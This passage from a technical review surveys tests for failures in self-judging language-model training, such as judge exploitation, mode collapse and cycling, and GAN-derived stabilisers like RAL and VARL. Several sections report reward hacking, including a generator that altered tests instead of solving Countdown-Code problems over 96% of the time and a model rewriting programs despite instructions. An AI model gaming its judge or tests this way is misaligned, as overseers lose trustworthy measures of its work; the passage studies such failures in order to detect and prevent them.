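A pass rate that rises faster than accuracy is a sign of exploitation, and so is a shrinking difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. In Zhou's main experiment, this difference fell from 0.31 to 0.06, which left the verdicts almost unrelated to correctness. Auditing the judge before the first update helps separate the two failures, because training cannot yet have caused it to accept wrong answers.

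Majority voting produces no written verdict, so He and colleagues log reward accuracy instead. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those from scoring against the correct answers. When rewards are 0 or 1, it equals one minus Tan and colleagues' noise rate.

A small labelled set can catch a large failure. With 128 problems, an accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a 20-point jump in the pass rate stands out but a slow decline of two or three points does not. With the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

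Zhou also proposes calculating a risk score before training, defined as the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge. The score was about 0.51 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and Zhou reports that it ranked the tested settings by how severe exploitation later became. This result is partly expected, because the same quantity makes up most of the gap between pass rate and accuracy that exists before training. A lower score also doesn't guarantee safety, since the 8-billion-parameter model started at about 0.30 and its gap still reached 0.62.

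The labelled problems measure accuracy less reliably if developers also use them to choose a checkpoint. Suppose developers test ten checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on 128 problems. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be about 7 points too high on average. Developers should therefore use one labelled set to decide when to stop training and another to measure the final model.

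Many studies don't keep this separation. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported results on tasks not used for selection, and 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the whole training loop. The paper adds that the final grader must also be independent, because unused tasks are little help if it makes the same errors as the training judge.

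### A judge from another family

Essays and stories have no answer key, so developers usually use a second judge. *Right in the Right Way*, for example, used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to compare stories during training and GPT-5.5, with a different prompt, to evaluate the result. The warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising after the second judge's score levels off or starts to fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers at every checkpoint. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another in comparable studies. This is good evidence that the panel was useful, but running three leading models this often is expensive.

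Disagreement between the judges is more informative than agreement. Zhou found that judges from other model families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training, so their scores can rise along with the training reward. The outside judge should therefore also grade some labelled problems, to measure how often it accepts wrong answers at that stage of training.

### The self-internalization gap

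Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a test, the self-internalization gap, that needs neither labels nor an outside judge. Their training judge checked each answer against a list of requirements that the generator could not see. The gap measures how close the generator has come to writing as it would if it could see the list.

At each checkpoint, the model receives 300 prompts together with their lists and writes ten answers to each. The same model then calculates how probable each answer is with the list in the prompt and without it. Write $\ell_{\text{list}}$ and $\ell_{\text{plain}}$ for the average log-probability per token in the two cases. The gap is

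$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{plain}} - \ell_{\text{list}}\big)$$

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as writing with the list and writing without it converge. A gap of −0.15 means that each token is on average 14% less probable without the list, since $e^{-0.15}$ is about 0.86. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the two distributions.

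In all four main training runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

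These correlations may make the test look more precise than it is. The gap and the panel's score both rise early in training, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. The agreement between the peaks is better evidence, although 100 steps is four evaluation intervals. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

The test cannot detect a problem that the list leaves out. With the strong judge on medical questions, the gap kept improving until the end of training. Yet when the panel compared answers without the list, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

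All of these runs used separate judges, so the test's value for self-judging models is unproven. A developer could try it on a self-judging model by replacing the list with the model's scoring instructions. The test would probably still miss shared errors, because a model that has learned something false can assign it a high probability with or without the instructions.

### Counting answers to detect collapse

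The simplest test for collapse, which needs no labels, is to sample many answers to each problem and record the share that goes to the most common one. An alarm can go off at a threshold such as the 95% that Hwang and Hwang used. Recording the most common answer across different problems also helps catch a model that answers "1" to everything.

Entropy summarises the whole spread of answers. If the answers to a problem have probabilities $p_i$, their entropy is

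$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and $e^H$ is an effective number of answers. Two equally common answers give 2, while a split of 95% to 5% gives 1.22.

Many training programs log the entropy of the next token instead of the variety of final answers, and the two measures can disagree. In the run of Shafayat and colleagues that ended with "1" for every problem, the text before the answer was close to random, so token entropy could have looked healthy even though the final answers had no variety left. Low token entropy doesn't prove failure either, because successful training with correct answers also makes a model more certain.

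The KL divergence from the original model is another useful measurement. He et al. calculated it after 600 steps of majority-vote training. It was 0.057 with 32 training problems, where the model stayed stable, and about twice that with 512, where the model collapsed. A jump in the divergence can be a sign of a change that affects many problems at once, but the right alarm level will differ between models.

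Pass@k requires labels. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the chance that k of them, chosen at random, include a correct one is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 64 sampled answers are correct, pass@1 is 3% and pass@32 is 75%. Collapse shows up as a fall in pass@k while pass@1 stays level or rises. Pass@k is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions, because 32 random guesses among four options almost always include the right one. Pass@k also doesn't show whether the correct answers differ from one another.

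### Predicting collapse before a long run

He et al. propose the Model Collapse Step to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning with known correct answers. They train each candidate using majority voting as the reward and record the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. A model that collapses later should have started with confidence that better matched its correctness.

The tests covered seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that collapsed later gained more on a set of competition problems when they trained with correct answers. The step at which a model collapsed, called the Model Collapse Step, predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Starting entropy was a poor predictor, since the base models that began with higher entropy collapsed sooner than their fine-tuned versions.

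With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven runs took 662 steps in total and about 1.19 billion tokens. Full training with correct answers would have taken 6.66 billion tokens. The models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Because of the wide gap between 22 and 112, the strong correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models. It is less clear that the method can rank models within a group.

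He and colleagues state that the method needs no correct labels for training, but finding the collapse step as they define it does require them, because reward accuracy compares the rewards with correct answers. The threshold is also far too low to warn someone in time to save a run, since nearly every reward is already wrong when reward accuracy falls below 1%.

### Comparing the outputs with a reference set

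For open-ended writing, one can count features instead of answers. *Right in the Right Way* used GPT-5.5 to label 200 stories by 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and amount of dialogue. For each feature, it calculated the entropy of the labels and their total variation distance from those of human stories, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. For example, if tone has only two labels, and 40% of human stories are sad but 90% of a model's are, the distance is 0.5.

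Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate against human stories but made its stories less varied and less like human ones, two problems that the win rate alone would not have revealed. Adding a discriminator reduced both.

Small samples differ by chance, so in this test even two sets of 200 human stories would be about 0.12 apart on a feature with ten equally common values. Checking features separately can also miss collapse, because a model that writes only one sad, slow story and one funny, fast story would still have a balanced mix of tones and speeds.

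GAN researchers often measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall within the region of real data, and recall is the share of real data that falls within the region of generated samples. A generator that perfectly reproduces only one of the eight clusters in the ring has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/8. High precision with falling recall is therefore the classic sign of mode collapse.

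A program finds these regions by turning each sample into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and drawing a ball around it that reaches its nearest neighbours. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, note that this method is sensitive to outliers. One unusual real image gets a very large ball, and poor generated images inside it then count as realistic. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes versions called α-precision and β-recall, which use only the most typical part of each distribution. It also covers authenticity, the share of samples that are not copies of training data.

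MAUVE, introduced in 2021, applies a similar idea to text. It embeds human and generated texts with a language model, sorts them into clusters and compares how often each kind of text falls into each cluster. The resulting score penalizes both generated text that people rarely write and human text that the model rarely produces. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets have the same distribution over the clusters. A falling score is a warning, but it does not show which of the two errors has grown, and a fluent false statement may not lower it.

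Neither precision and recall nor MAUVE has an established record of detecting failures in self-judging loops, so their use here is only a proposal. Most such loops also lack human reference texts, but developers could use samples from the original model instead. Falling recall would then show what the model had stopped producing, but not whether those outputs were any good.

### The birthday test

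*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) introduces a test that needs no reference set. It uses the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. The fewer distinct outputs a model can produce, the sooner a duplicate turns up.

If a model produces N different outputs with equal probability, the chance of at least one duplicate among s samples is about

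$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)}$$

This equals one half when

$$N = \frac{s^2}{2\ln 2}$$

If samples of 40 contain a duplicate half the time, the effective number of outputs is 1,600 divided by 1.386, or about 1,150. Arora and Zhang used the simpler estimate $s^2$, which gives 1,600 here.

Images are almost never identical in every pixel, so the researchers looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and the researchers inspected them by eye. For a standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of faces, samples of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. They estimated that the GAN could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. Another design, ALI, needed samples of about 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which implies up to a million distinct faces. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the GANs had not simply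 memorised their data.

Duplicates are hard to define for text because two long answers will rarely match word for word, even if the model has collapsed. Two mathematics answers could count as duplicates if they use the same method and reach the same result, and two stories if they share a setting, a main conflict and an ending. An embedding model can find the closest pairs, and a person can then check them against the written definition. The estimate depends heavily on that definition, so the trend between checkpoints matters more than any single value. The definition, prompts and sampling temperature must stay the same across checkpoints.

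A single very common output can make the test's estimate far too low. Suppose one output has a probability of 4% and the rest of the model's outputs never repeat. Samples of 40 would contain a duplicate about half the time, and the formula would again give roughly 1,150. Arora and Zhang saw something like this in a GAN trained on bedrooms. The most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. Once they ignored those images, the most similar remaining pairs did not look alike.

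It therefore helps to record which outputs repeat. If the duplicates are always the same stock reply, one can rerun the test without it. Overusing that reply may also be a fault, but a different one from having only 1,150 possible replies.

The result is also imprecise unless there are many samples. If 10 out of 20 batches of 40 contain a duplicate, the effective number could plausibly be anywhere from 600 to 2,500. Incoherent text passes the test easily because random strings rarely repeat, so the test must be used alongside a measure of quality. Using the test on self-judging language models is a proposal.

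### Scoring every generator with every judge

A cycle is hard to recognise from a single curve. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018), Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues saved 20 versions of a GAN's generator and 20 of its discriminator during one training run, then had every discriminator judge every generator. Each match used a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, so a discriminator could not win by calling everything fake.

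Olsson and colleagues summarised the results with a skill rating like those used in chess. The ratings rose during training and agreed well with a standard measure of image quality. Skipping matches between versions from distant points in training saves computation, and the ratings stayed informative without them.

Someone looking for cycles should keep the matches between distant checkpoints. Suppose the judge from step 200 gives that step's answers high scores, the judge from step 400 gives them low scores, and the judge from step 600 gives them high scores again. The judge has lost what it had learned by step 400. If the generator at step 600 is also producing such answers again, training has cycled. A single rating for each checkpoint can hide this, because a ranking can't show that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

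For a language model, a test with 20 checkpoints and 200 prompts requires 4,000 answers from the generators and 80,000 verdicts from the judges. At 500 tokens each, the verdicts use 40 million tokens, or only about 4% of one full training run in the cost comparison by He and colleagues.

Researchers have tried parts of this on language models. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, each version of the judge scored answers from the original model, and the scores drifted upwards. Fan and colleagues tested each round's questions on solvers from other rounds. A complete matrix for a self-judging loop is still only a proposal. In plain self-rewarding, the matrix would be more likely to reveal drift than a cycle, because the judge isn't trained against the generator.

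The method can also miss failures. The judges in the GAN experiment rated samples one at a time, so a generator with little variety could still score highly. In a simple test where the generator became nearly perfect, its later discriminators stopped giving useful judgements, but discriminators that had trained against ten past generators could still judge old samples.

### The duality gap

Grnarova and colleagues measure how far a GAN is from equilibrium by asking how much each network could gain if the other stayed fixed. With V for the GAN objective, the duality gap is

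$$\text{DG}(G,D) = \max_{D'} V(D',G) - \min_{G'} V(D,G')$$

The first term is the objective when the best possible judge replaces the current one, and the second is the objective when the best possible generator replaces the current one instead. At an equilibrium neither replacement changes the objective, so the gap is zero.

Suppose two kinds of image are equally common in the data, but the generator makes only one of them and the judge gives every image a score of 1/2. The objective is then −1.386, the same as in a perfect GAN. Retraining the judge would raise the objective to −0.955, because the new judge would score the overproduced kind at 1/3 and the missing kind at 1. Retraining the generator against the current judge would leave the objective at −1.386, because that judge gives every image the same score. The duality gap is the difference between these two values, 0.43, so it can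 be used to detect a collapse that doesn't show up in the loss.

To estimate the duality gap in practice, one trains a copy of each network for a fixed number of steps against the frozen opponent. Grnarova and colleagues found that the gap was large and unsteady when a GAN moved between clusters. When a GAN settled on a single kind of handwritten digit, the gap was flat but stayed above zero. They also used the gap to identify the best point to stop training a small text GAN.

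Sidheekh and colleagues showed that the estimate can be wrongly near zero. If training is stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium, the copies start at the same point and may get stuck too. Adding a little random noise to their weights first usually lets them escape. Another method takes less compute. It picks the strongest opponents from saved checkpoints, much like Olsson and colleagues' matrix, but the strongest possible opponent may never have appeared during training.

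Measuring the duality gap is a proposal for language models, and it would take a lot of compute. Training each role for 50 steps at 20 checkpoints adds 2,000 steps, about twice the length of the longest majority-vote runs by He and colleagues. The measure also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. RARO nearly meets this assumption, but its tie rewards would require calculating each role's possible gain separately. In plain self-rewarding, the roles do not compete, so the duality gap has no clear meaning.

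### The spread of scores within a group

You can detect the loss of a usable signal by logging the standard deviation of rewards within each prompt's group of answers and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. A shrinking spread or a growing share of tied groups is a warning sign. Reading the answers helps identify the cause. If they are all the same, the generator has collapsed. If they differ but score equally, the judge is the likely cause, unless the answers are equally good.

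The measurement has to come before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because afterwards every untied group has the same spread. It also has to come before any filter that removes tied groups, an option Hwang and Hwang included in their analysis. Otherwise the log would show a healthy spread while fewer and fewer prompts contributed to training.

A wide spread of scores may still be noise, so it helps to have the judge score the same answers twice and check which differences persist. Even persistent differences can be wrong, so this test cannot replace labelled problems. Researchers have tracked the spread in self-judging loops, including Meta-Rewarding, and doing so takes almost no extra compute because training already produces the scores.

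The table lists the tests by failure and shows which ones researchers have tried on self-judging language models.

| Failure | Test | Bad sign | Tried on self-judging language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge exploitation | Hidden labelled problems | Pass rate rises faster than accuracy | Yes |
| Judge exploitation | Judge from another family | Its score stalls or falls while the reward rises | Yes |
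| Judge exploitation | Self-internalization gap | Gap stops closing or widens again | No, only with separate judges |
| Shared error | Hidden labelled problems, before training | Judge accepts many of the model's wrong answers | Yes |
| Mode collapse | Share of the most common answer | One answer reaches 95% of samples, or many problems get the same answer | Yes |
| Mode collapse | Pass@k | Falls while pass@1 stays level or rises | Yes |
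| Mode collapse | Model Collapse Step, in a short trial run | Reward accuracy drops below 1% early | Yes, on seven models |
| Mode collapse | Entropy of story features | Falls, or moves away from human stories | No, only with separate judges |
| Mode collapse | Precision and recall, or MAUVE | Recall falls while precision stays high, or MAUVE falls | Proposal |
| Mode collapse | Birthday test | Duplicates appear in smaller samples | Proposal |
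| Cycling | Every generator scored by every judge | Later judge accepts old outputs that an earlier one rejected | In part |
| Cycling | Duality gap | Large, unsteady or rising | Proposal, for opposing judges only |
| Loss of signal | Spread of scores within groups | More ties, or differences that vanish on rescoring | Yes |

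## GAN stabilisers applied to language models

GAN researchers have found many ways to stabilise training. Some smooth the judge's scores, some slow the judge's training or keep old outputs in its training data, and others encourage varied outputs. Several of these stabilisers have counterparts in language-model training. Most of the evidence comes from methods that add an opposing judge, so it applies only indirectly to a model that rewards itself.

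### Damping the rotation with a gradient penalty

The Dirac-GAN circles its solution because nothing makes the judge go flat once the generator has reached the data. A gradient penalty does. It adds a cost to the judge's loss that grows with the squared slope of its score. The version called R1 measures the slope at real samples:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

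Here D(x) is the judge's raw score, before the logistic function turns it into a probability, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. R2 does the same at generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2 and the judge's update gains one term:

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi - h f'(0)\,\theta - h\gamma\,\psi$$

The generator's update stays as it was. Mescheder and colleagues showed that the eigenvalues are now

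$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

Without the penalty, the real part of the eigenvalues was zero. Any positive γ makes it negative, so the pair spirals inwards if the training steps are small enough. With f′(0) = 0.5 and h = 0.1, as before, and γ = 0.2, the eigenvalues are −0.1 ± 0.49i. After 1,000 steps, the distance from the solution is roughly one seven-thousandth of its starting value, whereas without the penalty it had grown 3.5-fold.

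At this step size, γ must exceed 0.025, because a weaker penalty cannot offset the outward push of finite steps. The rotation disappears when γ reaches 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 here. Penalties stronger than this slow training. At γ = 4, the slower of the two eigenvalues is −0.064, compared with −0.5 at γ = 1, so the last part of the approach takes about eight times as long.

Mescheder and colleagues also proved that GANs in general converge with R1 or R2 if training starts close enough to the solution and the generator can match the data exactly. In their experiments on images from 1,000 categories, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while training with R1 stayed stable. A popular alternative, WGAN-GP, pushes the judge's slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the judge never goes flat, and the Dirac-GAN does not converge with it.

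### R3GAN

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained an image GAN using R1, R2 and a relativistic loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. With an ordinary loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between "real" and "generated". Pairing each generated image with a real one keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator has to cover them all.

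They tested the parts separately on three-digit images like those of Metz and colleagues, with 1,000 possible combinations:

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | R1 | Training diverged |
| Relativistic | R1 | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

With the relativistic loss, R1 alone failed at every strength tried from 0.1 to 100, although in theory it is enough near the solution. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to limit the judge's gradient on generated images, and that gradient exploded.

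The full model, R3GAN, reached a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 2.75 on a standard set of face images, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of that improvement probably came from a more modern network. In shorter runs, the new loss lowered the distance from 12.46 to 11.65, and the new network then lowered it to 7.05. The loss mainly made training stable enough for Huang and colleagues to drop the tricks that earlier GANs had relied on.

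### Why the penalty does not carry over to text

An image generator learns by following the slope of the judge's score back through the image. The slope describes how the score changes when the input changes slightly, such as when a pixel becomes a little brighter. Words can't change slightly, since no word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so a language model can't follow the slope back through the words it chooses.

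*Right in the Right Way* recounts how SeqGAN, a text GAN from 2017, used a policy gradient to get around the break in the gradient. The judge scores sampled text and the generator makes high-scoring text more likely, much as in GRPO today. This makes it possible to train the generator, but it also removes the reason for penalising the judge's slope, because the generator now learns only from differences in score between whole texts.

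Developers could penalise the slope of the judge's score with respect to token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. This might make the judge less sensitive to small changes in wording. But training does not use those slopes to update the generator, so the proof of convergence does not apply.

Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, may be a more natural counterpart to R1. In the Dirac-GAN, ψ is both the judge's slope and its only weight, so R1 and weight decay are the same penalty. In a large network they differ, and none of the language-model work below tests whether weight decay on the judge prevents oscillation.

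The early text GANs also used small networks that wrote poorly, so the judge could easily reject their outputs. TextGAIL, from 2021, used pretrained language models, but it also trained its generator on human-written text. When a generator already writes fluently, its outputs are harder to reject from the start, which is probably one reason adversarial training of language models has become more practical.

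### RAL: holding the judge back

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, a paper from the company Edison Scientific, describes the fullest recent test, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The generator and judge are separate Qwen3 models. The generator reasons about a question and writes an answer. The judge sees the question and the answer, but not the reasoning, and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. Apart from a format check, the generator's only reward is the probability the judge gives to A. GRPO trains the generator with a KL penalty, while the judge learns from labelled examples of both kinds of answer.

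RAL uses an update gate to stop the judge from getting too far ahead of the generator. The gate tracks a running average of the judge's accuracy on current answers. After a warm-up period, it skips the judge's update whenever that average is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After at most 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, the judge trains anyway so that it keeps up with changes in the generator.

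The researchers first used three tasks with known answers, but did not give the judge those answers as labels of correctness. The generator had to multiply four-digit numbers, write a program that combines given numbers to reach a target (Countdown-Code), or work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives scores as percentages. The Countdown-Code scores are average rewards, with 20% credit for a well-formed program that fails.

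| Task and generator size | Trained with a correctness check | RAL, judge as large as generator | RAL, larger judge | Supervised training on the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6 billion parameters | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4 billion) | 0.5 |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7 billion | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32 billion) | 44.9 |
| Molecular formulas, 8 billion | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32 billion) | 94.5 |

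With a large enough judge, RAL performed as well as training with a correctness check on the first two tasks. Its small leads are within the margin of error. It also trained for longer, and each method's reported score is its best on the evaluation problems, which favours longer runs because they offer more checkpoints to choose from.

The lead on molecular formulas is too large to be due to chance. It likely arises because GRPO gets no training signal from a right-or-wrong reward when every answer in a group is wrong, while the judge can still score those answers differently. But plain supervised training did better than either method, so this task may not need reinforcement learning.

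Judge size made a large difference. On Countdown-Code, smaller judges levelled off or got worse, and the successful judge was almost 19 times as large as the generator. As the generator learned to multiply, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, but it still tended to give lower scores to answers that were further from correct. A judge with near-chance accuracy can therefore still provide a useful reward.

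### Swings without forgetting

In a fourth experiment, RAL's generator wrote research paper abstracts without being told the subject. All the reference abstracts were biomedical. The researchers tested two judges. One trained alongside the generator. The other, a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each generated abstract with a real one and knew that the real abstracts were biomedical.

Against the frozen judge, the reward rose steadily, and 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With the live judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first but then recovered. The judges also differed in other ways, since Haiku was a different model and gave only right-or-wrong verdicts. Still, the repeated oyster abstracts are what one would expect from a judge that cannot respond to repetition.

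The last and hardest task was to write an abstract for a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, given only its title. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Here the researchers added two more stabilisers:

- A replay buffer supplied a third of the judge's training examples. It held answers from the generator's last 500 batches, and each came with its reference abstract.
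- A second copy of the judge computed the rewards. At each judge update, this copy moved 0.5% of the way towards the copy in training, so it took about 138 updates for half of any change to reach the reward.

Five language models then had to distinguish the generated abstracts from real ones. They mistook RAL's abstracts for real ones about 35% of the time, compared with at most 4% for abstracts from the untrained generator and several leading models. Human experts mistook RAL's abstracts for real ones in 55% of comparisons, where 50% is chance. The rate for the untrained generator was 44%, so the gain is less certain with human judges.

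The judge's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high, so the swings look more like an arms race than a true cycle. However, the buffer reached back only 500 batches, so the judge may have forgotten older tricks undetected. The quality of the abstracts also fluctuated, and the researchers list stability as an unsolved problem. They ran this experiment only with both additions, so it can't show how much each one helped.

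### VARL: combining a discriminator with a correctness check

*Right in the Right Way* describes a related method from MIT called Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL). Its reward is the judge's probability that a human wrote the output, or 0 if the output fails a check. The generator and judge start as separate copies of one model.

VARL's judge trains on equal parts of two buffers. One holds the most recent outputs that passed the check, and the other holds a random selection of all such outputs since the start of training. Both buffers exclude failed outputs because the judge's score has no effect on them. The judge updates only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

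The choice of reward is also a stabiliser. If a kind of output is r times as common in human writing as in the generator's, an ideal judge gives it a probability of r/(1 + r) of being human. Many adversarial methods use the logarithm of r as the reward. This is −6.9 for an output that the generator produces a thousand times as often as humans do, and it has no lower limit. Such extreme values make GRPO's updates erratic. A negative reward would also be worse than the zero for a wrong answer, so the generator could gain by answering wrongly. Using the probability as the reward avoids both problems because it stays between 0 and 1.

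In the bug-fixing experiment, VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite each program from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were about as small as those of human programmers.

For stories, the "check" was whether a language model preferred the generated story to a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. More than half of the stories from ordinary reinforcement learning had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's mix of tones stayed much closer to that of human stories.

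In another experiment, an opposing judge reversed an exploit in a version of Countdown-Code where the generator could pass by altering the test instead of solving the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell, ending at 1%. The formula for the ideal judge explains the fall. About 10% of the example solutions also cheated, so if half of the generator's passing outputs had cheated, an ideal judge would have scored cheating at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or 0.17, and honest solutions at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.50), or 0.64.

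The judge's input also affects stability. When the judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely. Training became steadier when another model first summarised each story's plot, style and tone for the judge. The researchers say their engineering reduced instability but did not eliminate it. They do not report runs without the buffers or the accuracy threshold, so RARO's run without replay remains the clearest evidence that memory affects stability.

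VARL's discriminator did not improve accuracy on its own, whereas RAL's judge did. The results are compatible, since RAL needed larger judges and thousands of steps. VARL's discriminator was the same size as its generator, and one pass through the bug-fixing data took only about 170 steps.

### Encouraging variety

A judge that scores one output at a time cannot directly detect that all the outputs are alike. Minibatch discrimination, a GAN technique from 2016, lets the judge compare the samples in a batch, so it can treat near-copies as evidence that the batch is generated. StyleGAN used a simpler version that gives the judge a measure of how much the batch varies. The effect can be small. Huang and colleagues cite a test on the three-digit images in which this version raised the number of digit combinations produced from 857 to 881.

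A language model can take several answers as input at once, so discrete text is no obstacle here. But a GAN's judge also receives batches of real data, from which it can learn how much variety is normal. A self-judging model has no such sample of human answers, and the right amount of variety depends on the prompt. Most arithmetic problems have one right answer, while a request for a poem has many good ones.

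The rare-answer bonus of Hwang and Hwang works without such a comparison, but it also rewards variety on problems with only one correct answer. The discriminators in RAL and VARL handle these problems better, without looking at whole batches, because they penalise only what is more common in the generator's output than in the references. A language-model judge that compares whole batches of generated and human text could help further, but neither RAL nor VARL tries one.

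### What changes when the judge shares the generator's weights

RAL and VARL keep the judge separate from the generator. When the two share weights, an update gate is less effective, because skipping the judge's examples slows its learning but the generator's updates still change it. A shared judge also cannot be larger than the generator. In RAL, judges of equal size fell 8 and 14 points short of a correctness check on two tasks and beat it on the third, so the size limit is a disadvantage but doesn't always prevent good results. RAL's judges answered without reasoning, and a shared model that reasons before judging, as RARO's does, may partly make up for its size.

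Replay requires only a judge that learns to reject the generator's outputs, and RARO shows that replay can help when a single model is both generator and judge. In plain self-rewarding, the judge never learns to reject those outputs, so neither replay nor a gate can help much.

### A slowly updated judge

Slowing the judge's updates is possible in any loop. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for majority voting. In one version, a second copy of the model, the teacher, answers each question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the main model's training label. After each step, the teacher moves towards the main model by about 1% of the difference between them at first and 0.01% at the end. After a 300-step run, the starting model would still make up about a fifth of the teacher.

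Zhang and colleagues compared this with labels from the current model and from a frozen teacher. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 problems from DAPO.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 |
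| Correct answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 |

The gains on MATH-500 are small enough to be chance, but label accuracy during training differed more clearly. The accuracy of the current model's labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The frozen teacher's accuracy stayed about the same throughout, and the slowly updated teacher's steadily improved. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 91.9% on GSM8K when trained with the slowly updated teacher and 64.1% when trained on the current model's votes.

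Another version took the labels from the current model's answers to a reworded question. It stayed stable on an easier set of problems but collapsed on DAPO. Separating the teacher from the latest updates seems to have protected training better than rewording the question did.

### Why slowing an error does not correct it

GAN developers often average the generator's weights over many steps and use the average to produce images. This can help when the generator and discriminator circle the solution, as they can in the Dirac-GAN, because their average position over a full turn is the solution. A self-judging model usually drifts in one direction instead, so averaging its weights only gives an earlier point on its path.

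The same holds for a slow teacher. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one 40%. The teacher starts as a copy and labels by majority vote, so it marks the wrong answer as correct. Training then makes the model favour that answer more, and the teacher follows the model, so the averaging never changes the label. The slow teacher doesn't even delay this error, because the wrong answer gets the full reward however narrow its lead.

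A slow teacher delays errors that arise during training. If the main model starts to answer "1" to everything, the teacher keeps giving its older answers for a while, so the main model's new answers earn no reward. This probably explains most of the stability that Zhang and colleagues observed. The labels could also improve during training, because practice on some questions can teach the model to solve others, but a slow teacher delays those improvements too. In RAL's averaged judge, half of any change takes 138 updates to reach the reward, whether it removes a blind spot or creates one.

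*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests shared weights in video generation. It trains a video generator with a small reward network that reads the generator's own internal features. Unlike text, video lets gradients flow from the reward into the output, so the generator exploits the reward quickly. With a fixed reward network, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps while the share of test videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%.

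Updating the reward network on the generator's latest videos did not stop the generator from learning to make nearly still videos. In one run, the share of videos with motion rose to 90% and then fell to 19%. In a related run, Su and colleagues measured a share of 47% at step 400 with the generator's own weights and 58% with a running average of them. Without averaging, the share had been 67% at step 375, so the averaged model may have been lagging behind the decline.

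The method that held up also used real videos to guide the generator. It stopped pushing a generated video's score up once the score matched that of a real video for the same prompt, and it kept the two videos' internal features close. With this method, 82% to 87% of the generated videos had motion. These results cover at most about 300 generator updates, whereas the unanchored run had made 550 when its share reached 19%, so the share could still fall later.

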